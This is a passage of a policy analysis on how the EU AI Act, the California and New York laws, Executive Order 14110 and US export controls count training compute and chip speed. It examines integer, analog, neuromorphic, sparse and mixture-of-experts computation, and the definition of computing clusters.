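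Neither definition matches the way engineers count. An assignment stores a value, so a literal reading would count storing the running total after each multiply-accumulate as an operation. Each multiply-accumulate would then be three operations instead of the usual two, and a model would reach the EU threshold after 6.7 × 10^24 operations as engineers count them. Neither of the Commission's counting methods includes assignments.

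The omission of integer operations could matter more. Suppose a developer trained a model with whole-number arithmetic and multiplied each result by a floating-point scale factor to keep it in range. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, each token would require 200 million integer operations but only 10,000 rescalings. If only the rescalings counted, a run of 10^25 operations would count as 5 × 10^20. The Commission's guidelines tell providers to count all operations equally "independently of floating-point precision", which covers short floating-point formats but leaves the status of integers unclear. The Commission's formula for estimating compute does not depend on the number format, so a provider who applied it would include the integer work. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

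Optical training could fit both definitions, depending on the number format. Lightmatter's processor works on blocks of numbers that share an exponent. These are still integers scaled by an exponent, and neither definition requires that a digital circuit do the multiplication.

An analog memory array is harder to classify. Its voltages and conductances are real numbers, but no integer or exponent represents them inside the array. A lawyer could argue that the word "typically" in the definition allows for them. The lawyer could also rely on the American wording, because the converters at the edges of the array handle integers. In a 256-by-256 array, though, an official could count two operations per cell, for a total of 131,072, or count only the 512 conversions of inputs and outputs, for a total 256 times smaller.

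Digital neuromorphic chips, such as Intel's Loihi 2, add up weights stored as small integers. The American wording clearly covers integer additions, but the European wording, read literally, does not.

| How the machine calculates during training | EU wording | US wording | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, floating-point | Covered | Covered | Nothing important |
| Digital, integer | Only the rescaling, if read literally | Covered | Whether the EU threshold measures work or a number format |
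| Optical, with shared exponents | Probably covered | Probably covered | Whether a court would accept light as doing arithmetic on such numbers |
| Analog memory array | Doubtful | Arguable | Whether to count cells or conversions |
| Digital spikes with integer weights | Not covered, if read literally | Covered | Whether to count inputs that did not spike |

The text New York's legislature originally passed counted "computational operations" and gave integer and floating-point operations only as examples, so an official could have included analog and optical operations under a plain reading. Later amendments narrowed the wording to match California's.

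### Two ways to count

The European Commission lets providers estimate training compute by any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true total is 10.4 × 10^24, just over the threshold. Providers must make the estimate before the main training run begins. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, and give the figure to two significant digits.

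One method starts from the model's architecture. For a large language model that uses all its weights on every token, the Commission gives this approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 follows from the way training works. On the way forward, each weight takes part in one MAC per token, which is two operations. On the way back, the computer needs two more MACs per weight, one to pass the error to the previous layer and one to work out how the weight should change. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or about 10^25 operations, which puts it right at the EU threshold. (Models that use only some of their weights on each token need a different calculation, which the next section covers.)

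This formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones, which takes more operations as the text gets longer. A footnote in the guidelines permits the omission if the number of parameters is well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Practically every language model meets that condition, since an input of 100,000 tokens requires only about 8,300 parameters. The footnote appears to be mistaken. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the guidelines cite on the same page, applies the condition to the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. By that paper's formula, attention adds about 7% to the operation count for a model 10,000 numbers wide with texts of 8,192 tokens, but 83% with texts of 100,000. Developers usually save such long texts for a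 short final phase, so the error over a whole training run is normally much smaller.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak that the chips achieve on average. With a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and the American threshold in about 293 days.

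Both methods should give the same answer, but the hardware method is often more practical for outsiders. Leading developers seldom publish the number of parameters or tokens, whereas an outsider may learn from a chip supplier or a power company roughly how many chips a data centre has. Utilisation is the hardest figure for an outsider to estimate. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation for the two of its eight example models that it estimated from hardware.

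An 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one, but an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. An outsider who estimates the total from the chips and the training dates will therefore be off by a factor of two if they assume the wrong number format.

Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of leading models' training compute on the forum LessWrong, ran into this problem in December 2026. Nesov had guessed that training models in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations at 8 bits. After Anthropic indicated that the true figures were lower, Nesov suggested in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the company might have trained at 16 bits, with about half the hardware Nesov had assumed.

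As a general rule, the Commission requires providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic training text, even text the developer discards, unless the text is publicly available. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps one trillion. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter per token. Because all 10 trillion tokens count, they add 2 × 10^24 operations to the total.

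The count excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of auxiliary models that score answers. It also excludes the training of the parent model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger parent. If the student took 10^24 operations to train and the parent took 10^26, the student's count is 10^24 plus any operations the parent used to write private training text. On any hardware, including ordinary GPUs, this exclusion can make the count a poor indicator of the student's capabilities.

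### Counting on analog and spiking machines

On an analog machine, an official can still count the chips and the hours, but the peak speed depends on the makers' convention of counting two operations per memory cell. A chip reaches that speed only when useful weights fill the whole array, so utilisation would have to mean the share of cells in use, which an official could learn only from the developer's software. A spiking chip has no natural peak speed, and low utilisation may mean it is working well.

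Counting the equivalent digital operations solves most of the problem for analog and optical machines. If such a machine trains an ordinary transformer with backpropagation, 6 × parameters × tokens still applies, because the formula depends only on the size of the network and the amount of data. The total is still a reasonable proxy for capability if the machine is precise enough for the model to learn as well as it would on a GPU.

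Noise complicates the count slightly. Engineers can reduce it by repeating each multiplication and averaging the results. Four repetitions halve the noise, but the machine does four times the work to train the same model. The Commission doesn't count recalculating intermediate results to save memory, and the same reasoning suggests counting the four repetitions once. An official who estimated the total from the number of chips and their running time would count all four.

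A count of equivalent operations is less useful when the machine learns in a different way. Some researchers propose analog circuits that settle into equilibrium twice, under slightly different conditions, and adjust each weight according to the difference. Such a circuit makes no backward pass, and it settles continuously, with no definite number of steps. An official could calculate how many operations a GPU would need to simulate the circuit, but the number would depend on the length of the simulation's time steps.

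Operation counts are similarly ambiguous for spiking networks, even when they run on digital chips. In the earlier example, 2% of a neuron's 1,000 inputs spike at each of 50 time steps, so the chip performs 1,000 additions. An ordinary neuron doing the same job in one pass would perform 1,000 MACs, or 2,000 operations. A GPU that simulated all 50 steps, including the silent inputs, would perform 100,000 operations.

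Suppose the same proportions held throughout training and an equivalent ordinary network needed 10^25 operations. The total would be 5 × 10^24 if only the additions were counted, which is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and the American one, and 5 × 10^26 if the full simulation were counted, which is above both. The Commission's 30% margin is too small to cover this hundredfold difference, and none of the laws specifies which count to use.

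Regulators could make results consistent by choosing one of these counts, but that would not show what the count predicts about a model's capability. The link between compute and capability comes from experience with transformers, and nobody has trained spiking models large enough to show whether they follow a similar pattern.

### Do the thresholds apply to neuromorphic systems?

Kashif and colleagues go further and call compute thresholds "inapplicable" to neuromorphic systems, because such systems perform few floating-point operations per task. Their main evidence is IBM's NorthPole test, which measured the running of a finished model, whereas the thresholds count training. (The paper also defines FLOPs as a speed, in operations per second.)

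The NorthPole model is small enough that it would have fallen below the thresholds on any hardware. It has 3 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 1.8 × 10^22 operations, less than a fifth of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. Kashif and colleagues also suggest that NorthPole needs roughly a hundredth of the H100's operations for comparable accuracy, but they derive this figure from synaptic events, which NorthPole does not use.

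Spiking models do not currently avoid the count just by being spiking models. Researchers usually train them on GPUs, and the training operations count in full even if the model later runs on a neuromorphic chip. If they train on a digital neuromorphic chip instead, the American wording covers its integer additions. The claim that spiking models avoid the count is fair for analog spiking hardware, which has no agreed unit, but it is too broad for spiking models in general.

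The paper's point about chips that keep learning while in use is more persuasive. A recital of the AI Act counts work that enhances a model "prior to deployment", but the Commission also expects providers to monitor compute over the model's entire lifecycle. If a million devices each learned from their own surroundings, it is unclear whether they would count as one model or a million. The amounts are still tiny, however. A chip that made 10^12 weight updates per second continuously for a year would add about 3 × 10^19 operations. More than 300,000 such chips would have to pool what they had learned to reach 10^25.

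### Challenging the presumption in the EU

The EU can correct a misleading count because Article 51 makes a model's capabilities the test, and exceeding 10^25 operations only creates a presumption about them. According to the Commission, a provider can contest the presumption by submitting with its notification evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced models. The provider is also well advised to include details of the architecture, data and training techniques. It bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the count exceeds the threshold.

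A provider cannot argue that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, because the Commission thinks the risk remains and needs continuing attention. The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments and end if it accepts them, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

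This procedure would give developers with unusual hardware a remedy. If an analog machine performed the equivalent of 2 × 10^25 operations but noise left the model no better than a much smaller one, the developer could show this with test results, and nobody would need to settle the true number of analog operations. The standard for an advanced model also rises over time, so a model only slightly above 10^25 should become easier to exempt.

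The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. A powerful model trained on a spiking machine could therefore come under the rules however few operations its training used, but only if someone identified it first. The California and New York laws have no comparable procedure, because the 10^26 figure is part of their definition of a frontier model.

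### Thresholds as a first filter

The fullest defence of compute thresholds is Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's 2024 paper *Training Compute Thresholds*. They argue that compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it before training ends, and that outsiders can verify it. Other indicators come later or cost more. For example, a regulator can test a model's abilities only once the model exists, and can count its users only after release. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. They would use it as an initial filter to select models for closer scrutiny, then base the developer's obligations on evaluations.

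In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, published the same year, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker gives examples of small models that outperform much larger ones, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which surpassed Falcon 180B less than a year after Falcon's release. Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, and Llama's 15 trillion imply about 7 × 10^23, so the better model needed less than a fifth of the compute. Hooker also notes that developers can improve a finished model by letting it reason for longer, use tools or generate several answers and pick the best, none of which adds to the training total.

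Both sides agree that the proxy is imperfect, so their disagreement depends largely on which errors a filter can tolerate. False alarms do little harm if the next step is an evaluation, and Heim and Koessler's defence addresses them well. Misses are more serious because a model the filter misses may never be evaluated, and Hooker's examples are all potential misses. The EU's power to designate models offers some protection against misses, but the American laws offer less, so Hooker's criticism applies more strongly to them.

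The SRAM-based machines from Cerebras and Groq make long chains of reasoning faster. If a developer uses them to let a finished model generate 100 times as many tokens before it answers, the model may solve much harder problems while its training compute stays the same. These extra operations count toward training compute only if they produce material for further training, as they do in reinforcement learning.

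Later evidence has weakened the claim that outsiders can verify the totals. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high. California may also come to rely less on its threshold. In *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the governor announced recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies.

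### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan's figures also raise doubts about the American threshold of 10^26 operations. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts.

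These models are therefore not "frontier models" as California defines the term, even though some were among the best in the world when they appeared. Anthropic remains subject to the law if it has trained any model above the threshold. But duties tied to a particular frontier model, such as publishing a transparency report before its release, would not apply to models below it. The EU threshold is ten times lower and would still cover a model trained with a half or a quarter of 10^26 operations.

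New kinds of hardware do not explain the shortfall. Anthropic trains Claude on GPUs, Google's tensor processing units and Amazon's Trainium chips, and everyone counts operations the same way on all three. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, a model that once required 3 × 10^26 operations requires 10^26. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's algorithms improved by about that much in 2026.

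The growth of computing clusters has the opposite effect, since a developer that uses more computing power for each training run will eventually exceed any fixed threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore cover a large but inefficient model and miss a better one from a developer with superior methods. Changing the number could not solve this problem, because the two models differ in how much each operation achieved, which a count of operations does not measure.

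## Dense and sparse operations

Multiplying a number by zero adds nothing to a running total, so a computer that skips such multiplications gets the same answer with less work. A rule that counts operations must specify whether skipped ones count. Counting them can double a chip's rated speed and change the figure for a model's training compute by a factor of 20.

Engineers use the word "sparse" for several ways of skipping work. Some chips skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern. Some models leave most of their parameters unused for any given token, regardless of the chip they run on. Neuromorphic chips calculate only when a signal arrives.

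### Two zeros in every four

Since 2020, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, a pattern called structured sparsity. Suppose four weights are 0, 3, 0 and −2, and the matching inputs are 5, 1, 4 and 2. A dense calculation takes four MACs and gives 0 + 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. For the sparse mode, software stores only the 3 and the −2, with two bits for each to mark its position. The chip uses those bits to select the matching inputs, 1 and 2, and gets −1 with two MACs.

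The arithmetic circuits run no faster in sparse mode. Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives an 8-bit speed of about 3,958 trillion operations per second, with a note that the figure assumes sparsity. The chip actually performs at most 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the other half of the advertised figure counts multiplications by zero that it skips.

The pattern is also strict. If a random 60% of a model's weights were zero, about 18% of the groups of four would still contain three or four non-zero weights. Developers would have to set some of those to zero, which can damage the model, or go back to dense processing. A group with three zeros runs no faster than a group with two.

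Training gains less from this mode than the data sheet suggests. Each layer needs three equally large matrix multiplications. One of them computes the corrections to the weights by multiplying inputs by errors. It doesn't use the weights themselves, so zeros among the weights speed up only the other two. If those two took half as long, the total would fall from three units of time to two, a speed-up of 1.5 times. The software also has to choose new zeros as the weights change, and the remaining steps of training take as long as before.

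Measured gains are smaller still. In 2024 the developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, made selected layers of an image model run 1.3 times faster in training, but the whole run was only 6% faster. In *Accelerating Transformer Inference and Training with 2:4 Activation Sparsity* (2025), Daniel Haziza and colleagues at Meta looked for zeros in the values passing through a language model instead of in its weights, and used a function that turns every negative value into zero. This made the model's feed-forward blocks, which hold most of its weights, up to 1.3 times faster with no loss of accuracy. If those blocks took half of the training time, the whole run would be about 13% faster.

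### Sparsity in the US rules

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) introduced the TPP score for chips, it specified that a chip able to process both sparse and dense matrices is scored on its dense speed. The bureau's *Commerce Control List* still had the same wording in August 2026. At 8 bits, the H100 scores about 15,800 on its dense speed and would score about 31,700 on its sparse speed. Both figures far exceed 4,800, the score at which the strictest entry covers a data-centre chip whatever its size. The choice matters more for a chip with a dense 8-bit speed of 400 trillion operations per second, which scores 3,200, below that threshold, but would score 6,400 if BIS accepted a doubled figure for sparse speed.

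The dense convention is necessary because BIS otherwise assumes the highest speed the manufacturer claims in its literature. Without the convention, a marketing department's choice of which figure to advertise could decide whether a chip needed a licence.

A less restrictive entry, 3A991.p, covers chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second but has no clause on sparsity. A camera chip rated at 5 trillion dense operations per second and 10 trillion sparse ones could fall above or below that threshold, depending on which figure counts. The entry refers to the peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, which favours the dense figure because the chip never performs the computations that sparsity lets it skip. But a note to the entry says the result may correspond to the speed on a data sheet, which may assume sparsity.

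Executive Order 14110 had the same gap. It required reports on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second and did not mention sparsity. At 8 bits, a cluster would need about 50,500 H100s to reach that speed using the dense rating, but only 25,300 using the sparse rating. The 2024 proposal in the Federal Register closed the gap by adding the words "without sparsity" to the definition of a cluster.

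BIS did not add those words to the proposal's other threshold, which covers training runs "using more than" 10^26 operations. The words were hardly needed there, because a training run does not use operations that the chip skips. The California and New York laws also measure the computing power used in training, and they do not mention sparsity.

### The case for and against dense ratings

An exporter and an official can both calculate the same dense rating from a chip's number of arithmetic circuits and its clock speed. A sparse rating also requires an assumption about how many zeros the model contains. The maker of a chip that can skip every zero could assume 50% zeros and claim twice the dense speed, or assume 90% and claim ten times, without altering the chip. On Nvidia's hardware, the training measurements suggest that the dense figure is much closer to real performance than the doubled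 sparse figure.

The convention is less fair as a measure of hardware built to exploit irregular zeros, because a dense rating doesn't reflect the multiplications such hardware can skip. A Cerebras core starts a multiplication only when a non-zero value arrives, so it can skip zeros wherever they fall. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024), by Abhinav Agarwalla and colleagues, including Cerebras staff, describes removing up to 70% of the weights from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and continuing its training. After fine-tuning, the sparse models performed as well as the original on the tasks tested. Removing 70% of the multiplications could make the work at most 3.3 times faster, and the paper reports that the speed-up from sparsity on Cerebras machines closely matched the theoretical one.

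A designer could even take advantage of the omission. Imagine a chip with a dense 8-bit speed of 550 trillion operations per second and circuits that can skip three-quarters of the multiplications in a suitable model. Its TPP would be 4,400, less than a third of the H100's. On that model, however, it would do the work of a dense chip running at 2,200 trillion operations per second, slightly more than an H100. (A separate limit on performance per unit of chip area might still catch it.)

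This matters more if developers can train the most capable models with most of their weights at zero. Agarwalla and colleagues started from a small model that Meta had already trained densely, so their result does not show that irregular sparsity works from the beginning of a large run. Until someone shows that it does, a sparse rating would mostly reflect optimistic claims in data sheets, and BIS has good reason to keep the dense one. Developers of large models already rely heavily on another kind of sparsity, but it runs on ordinary dense circuits.

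### Models that use a few experts at a time

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through every large matrix. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of these matrices with many alternative sets, called experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring few process it. If a layer has 128 experts and four process each token, the token uses one thirty-second of the layer's expert weights. The chip still multiplies dense matrices within each chosen expert. Skipping the other experts saves arithmetic, but their weights still take up memory.

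Consider a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives two very different totals:

- by active parameters, 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 operations
- by total parameters, 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

The lower total is below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 and the American threshold of 10^26, while the higher total exceeds both.

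Only the lower total counts operations that the computer performs. Training adjusts all the parameters, because different tokens go to different experts, but each parameter is used, on average, for only a twentieth of the text, or 1 trillion tokens. Multiplying six operations by 1 trillion parameters and 1 trillion tokens again gives 6 × 10^24.

Counting operations by total parameters can give a physically impossible figure, as it does for DeepSeek's V3 model. The Chinese company reported in 2024 that V3 had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations by active parameters and 6 × 10^25 by total parameters. The main training run took 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same 8-bit speed as the H100. To perform 6 × 10^25 operations in that time, each chip would have had to run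 at about 6,200 trillion operations per second, over three times its dense peak and well above its sparse rating.

### Operations performed under the EU guidelines

The European Commission's guidelines do not mention mixture of experts, sparsity or skipped operations. Their general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations "performed" in each pass. Idle experts perform no operations, so the method implies a count based on active parameters.

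The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a draft for public comment, applied the Commission's shortcut formula to the parameters "active per forward pass". The final guidelines apply it to "the total number of model parameters", but only for "some dense" language models. The two versions agree for dense models because every parameter in them is active. A provider who overlooked the word "dense" and used the final formula for the example above would overstate its training compute twentyfold.

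The draft also named mixture of experts as a way of combining smaller models, and asked providers to include the compute used to train the originals. This applies to a developer that trains several models separately and then joins them. If eight models took 10^24 operations each and joint training took another 3 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, just over the threshold. More commonly, developers train all the experts together from the start, so there are no earlier models to add. The Commission dropped the example from the final text but kept the principle for merged or reused weights.

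Counting the operations performed makes sense for mixture of experts, but with irregular sparsity it makes the count depend on the type of hardware. Suppose a developer fixes 70% of a model's weights at zero, and training it on a GPU in dense mode takes 2 × 10^25 operations, including the multiplications by zero. A machine that skipped all those multiplications would perform only 6 × 10^24. Both machines would produce the same model from the same text, but only the GPU's total would exceed the EU threshold. The Commission could remove the difference by counting multiplications by fixed zeros on both machines or on neither.

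Providers who estimate compute from their hardware can overstate it by combining a chip's sparse peak speed with utilisation measured against its dense peak. The Commission asks for peak speed without specifying which, although its own examples use dense speeds. For one model it multiplies 370,000 hours on H100s by 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. A provider who took the sparse 16-bit speed from the data sheet and kept the 50% would get about 1.3 × 10^24, which is double that figure and well beyond the permitted 30% error. Either speed gives the right answer if the provider measures utilisation against the same speed, since 50% of the dense peak is 25% of the sparse one.

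The table sets out the treatment of skipped operations in each measure.

| Measure | Wording on sparsity | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 3A090 | Dense speed for chips that process both kinds of matrix | Skipped operations do not count; unclear for a chip with only a sparse mode |
| US chip entry 3A991.p | None | A data-sheet figure may include skipped operations |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | None | Unclear; the sparse rating would halve the number of H100s needed |
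| 2024 BIS proposal, clusters | "Without sparsity" | Skipped operations do not count |
| US training thresholds, federal and state | None | Operations used in training count, so idle experts do not |
| EU guidelines, count from the model | None; refers to operations performed | Idle experts do not count |
| EU guidelines, count from the hardware | None; examples use dense speeds | A provider may double the total by mistake |

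### What the count by active parameters misses

A count of operations may be a poor guide to what a mixture-of-experts model can do. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Changxin Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group trained a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model on the same 1 trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had 17.5 billion parameters, with about 0.85 billion active for each token, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. The two performed about equally well.

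The dense model took about 3.7 × 10^22 operations. The mixture-of-experts model took 5.1 × 10^21 counting only active parameters, about a seventh of the dense model's figure. Counting total parameters would give 1.05 × 10^23, nearly three times the dense model's figure. In this comparison, the active-parameter count understated the mixture-of-experts model's ability relative to a dense model, and the total-parameter count overstated it.

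If the sevenfold advantage also held for the trillion-parameter example, its 6 × 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as a dense one trained with about 4 × 10^25, well over the EU threshold. The advantage varies with the model's design and scale, so regulators could not just multiply every total by seven. The problem is the threshold's number rather than the hardware, because the same GPUs can train both kinds of model.

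### Chips with no dense mode

Neuromorphic chips skip work in a less predictable way. Engineers count a chip's work in synaptic operations, one for each connection that a spike reaches. A million neurons with 1,000 outgoing connections each, spiking ten times a second, perform 10^10 synaptic operations per second. If the chip updates its neurons 1,000 times a second and every neuron spikes at every update, the figure rises a hundredfold, to 10^12.

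The total number of operations in a training run therefore depends on how active the network is. If the share of neurons that spike fell from 10% to 2% during training, the operations per token would fall to a fifth. A developer could record the total with counters on the chip, but would struggle to produce the forecast that the Commission requires before the run begins.

The speed of a chip that processes only spikes is harder to rate. BIS lists neural processors among the chips that 3A090 covers, but its rule on dense speeds applies only to chips that process both sparse and dense matrices. A spike-only chip may have no dense speed to report. BIS's general instruction to use the highest theoretically possible rate of MACs would then apply. An official could treat a spike as an input of 1, which makes each synaptic operation a MAC, but an exporter could reply that the chip only adds. That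 argument is weaker for Intel's Loihi 2, whose spikes can carry whole numbers that the chip multiplies by the weights.

Even then, the highest possible rate could mean the number of synaptic operations the circuits can perform per second, or the speed a dense chip would need to do the same job. Intel has published both kinds of figure for Hala Point, its system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. The system can process about 380 trillion synapses per second. Intel also rates it at up to 20,000 trillion operations per second on conventional neural networks, based on a test network with 90% of its connections removed and only 10% of its neurons active at a time. Such a network needs about 1% of the multiplications of a dense one, so the machine skipped most of the operations counted in that rating.

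The synaptic figure works out to about 0.66 trillion operations per second per chip, counting two operations per synapse, and the equivalent dense figure is about 17 trillion. Loihi 2 would therefore fall below the 8 trillion threshold in entry 3A991.p on the synaptic count and above it on the dense count. At 8 bits, its TPP would be about 5 or about 140, both far too low for the stricter 3A090 controls.

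Cerebras's processor is so fast that the uncertainty does not matter for it either. Its sparse rating of 125 petaFLOPS at 16 bits gives a TPP of 2 million. Even if its unpublished dense speed were only a tenth of its sparse speed, its TPP would be 200,000, over 40 times the 4,800 threshold.

The ambiguity would matter for a chip between these extremes. Suppose an event-driven chip could perform 250 trillion 8-bit operations per second and always skipped zeros. On models with 90% zeros, it would match a dense chip running at 2,500 trillion. Its TPP would be 2,000 if BIS counted the operations it performs, but 20,000, higher than the H100's, if BIS counted the equivalent dense speed. BIS could resolve the ambiguity by basing TPP on the rate at which the circuits perform operations when every input is active. That would give 2,000, a figure both sides could check, but the chip would score far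 below an H100 even if developers learned to train large models with 90% zeros.

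## Computing clusters: speed, network and location

A government that counts the operations used in training learns about a particular model, and perhaps only once the developer has planned the training in detail. A large cluster takes longer to build and is harder to hide. Executive Order 14110 therefore also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they had no model to train.

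The order, as published in the Federal Register, set three conditions for such a cluster, which would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The machines had to be in a single data centre, be "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s", and have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

The order does not explain these conditions, but their purposes are fairly clear. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach the order's threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days. The network condition separates machines that can work together on one model from machines that only share an owner. Location is partly another sign that the machines can work together, and it also lets officials know where the cluster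 is.

### How many chips reach the limit

The order does not name a number format, so the size at which a cluster becomes reportable depends on which format's speed its owner takes from the data sheet. The table shows the resulting sizes for the H100 and for Rubin, Nvidia's current data-centre GPU.

| Chip and format | Trillions of operations per second | Chips needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| H100, dense 16-bit | 989 | 101,000 |
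| H100, dense 8-bit | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| H100, sparse 8-bit | 3,958 | 25,300 |
| Rubin, dense 16-bit | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| Rubin, 8-bit, training | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, training | 35,000 | 2,900 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, inference | 50,000 | 2,000 |

For the H100, the size of the smallest reportable cluster varies by a factor of four, depending on which operations are counted. According to a 2024 contribution to a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, 22,000 H100s need 31 megawatts. At that rate, the smallest reportable cluster would draw about 36 megawatts if sparse 8-bit operations are counted and 142 megawatts if dense 16-bit operations are. For Rubin, the size varies by a factor of more than 12, and the cluster would be only 40 racks of 72 chips if the 4-bit training figure is used.

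The words "for training AI" narrow the choice a little. Nvidia publishes separate 4-bit speeds for Rubin in training and in inference, and the higher one depends on a feature it calls adaptive compression. An owner could reasonably use the lower one. It is harder to say whether 4-bit speeds should count at all. When President Biden signed the order in October 2023, developers trained large models mainly at 16 bits and had begun to use 8. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens with most of the arithmetic at 4 bits, and it performed about as well as one trained at 8 bits. That run took about 7 × 10^23 operations, far fewer than a frontier model needs. A research result could therefore make a cluster reportable even if its owner added no chips.

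The choice of number format also changes how quickly a cluster at the limit can train a model. Training at 4 bits and 40% utilisation, 2,900 Rubin chips would reach 10^26 operations in about a month. At 16 bits, the same chips would need about eight months.

The same words leave unclear whether chips built only to run models should count. IBM rates its 288-card NorthPole prototype at 115 × 10^15 operations per second at 4 bits, so about 870 such systems would reach 10^20. Since NorthPole cannot train a language model, its speed for training is arguably zero, and excluding it from the order would have been right. But inference chips can do part of the training in reinforcement learning. A developer can use them to generate millions of attempted answers and then send the best ones to GPUs, which update the weights.

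### What counts as a fast connection

"Transitively" means that two machines count as connected if a chain of fast links joins them. Without that word, the condition would miss large clusters, because they route traffic through layers of switches and hardly any two machines are cabled directly to each other.

Estimates of training time can easily leave out the time lost to communication between chips. A 2024 draft report for the IEEE estimates that a training job lasting 43.8 years on one A100, the predecessor of the H100, would take one day on 16,000 of them. Since 43.8 years is almost exactly 16,000 days, the estimate assumes that the chips lose no time to communication, though real clusters always lose some.

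The order does not specify where to measure the 100 Gbit/s. A typical server with eight H100s has eight network ports of 400 Gbit/s, one for each GPU, and exceeds the threshold whether an official looks at one port or adds them all up. Amazon's cloud servers with the same eight GPUs reach the same total of 3,200 Gbit/s through 32 network cards of 100 Gbit/s each, so no single card is "over 100 Gbit/s". An official who measured each connection separately would exempt a cluster of any size built from Amazon's servers, even though it could move as much data as one built from the typical servers.

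Measuring each machine's total bandwidth would close that gap, but the result would depend on what counts as a machine. Suppose an engineer replaces one eight-GPU server with eight small computers, each with one GPU and 100 Gbit/s of bandwidth. The bandwidth per GPU stays the same, but the total per machine falls from 800 Gbit/s to exactly 100, so the rule no longer covers the cluster. Bandwidth divided by computing speed would better measure whether chips can work together, because a 100 Gbit/s link that is fast enough for an older GPU may be too slow for one that is 35 times faster.

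### A cluster made of wafers

The network condition is likely to be hard to apply to wafer-scale machines, because most of their traffic stays on the wafer. The order's definition covers the wafer's arithmetic but not the connections between its 900,000 cores, because these are not "data center networking". A single wafer that reached 10^20 operations per second might fall outside the definition, because it would not be a set of machines.

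Reaching that speed would take 800 Cerebras wafers at their sparse rating of 125 petaFLOPS each, and more at their unpublished dense speed. The 128 machines that trained Jais 2 would have reached at most 16% of the limit, even if all of them had been the current model. Cerebras's deal with OpenAI is much larger. If each machine draws roughly 25 kilowatts, the deal's 750 megawatts would power about 30,000 machines, nearly 40 times the number needed at the sparse rating. OpenAI wants them for inference, but they can also train models, so an official could not dismiss them as easily as NorthPole.

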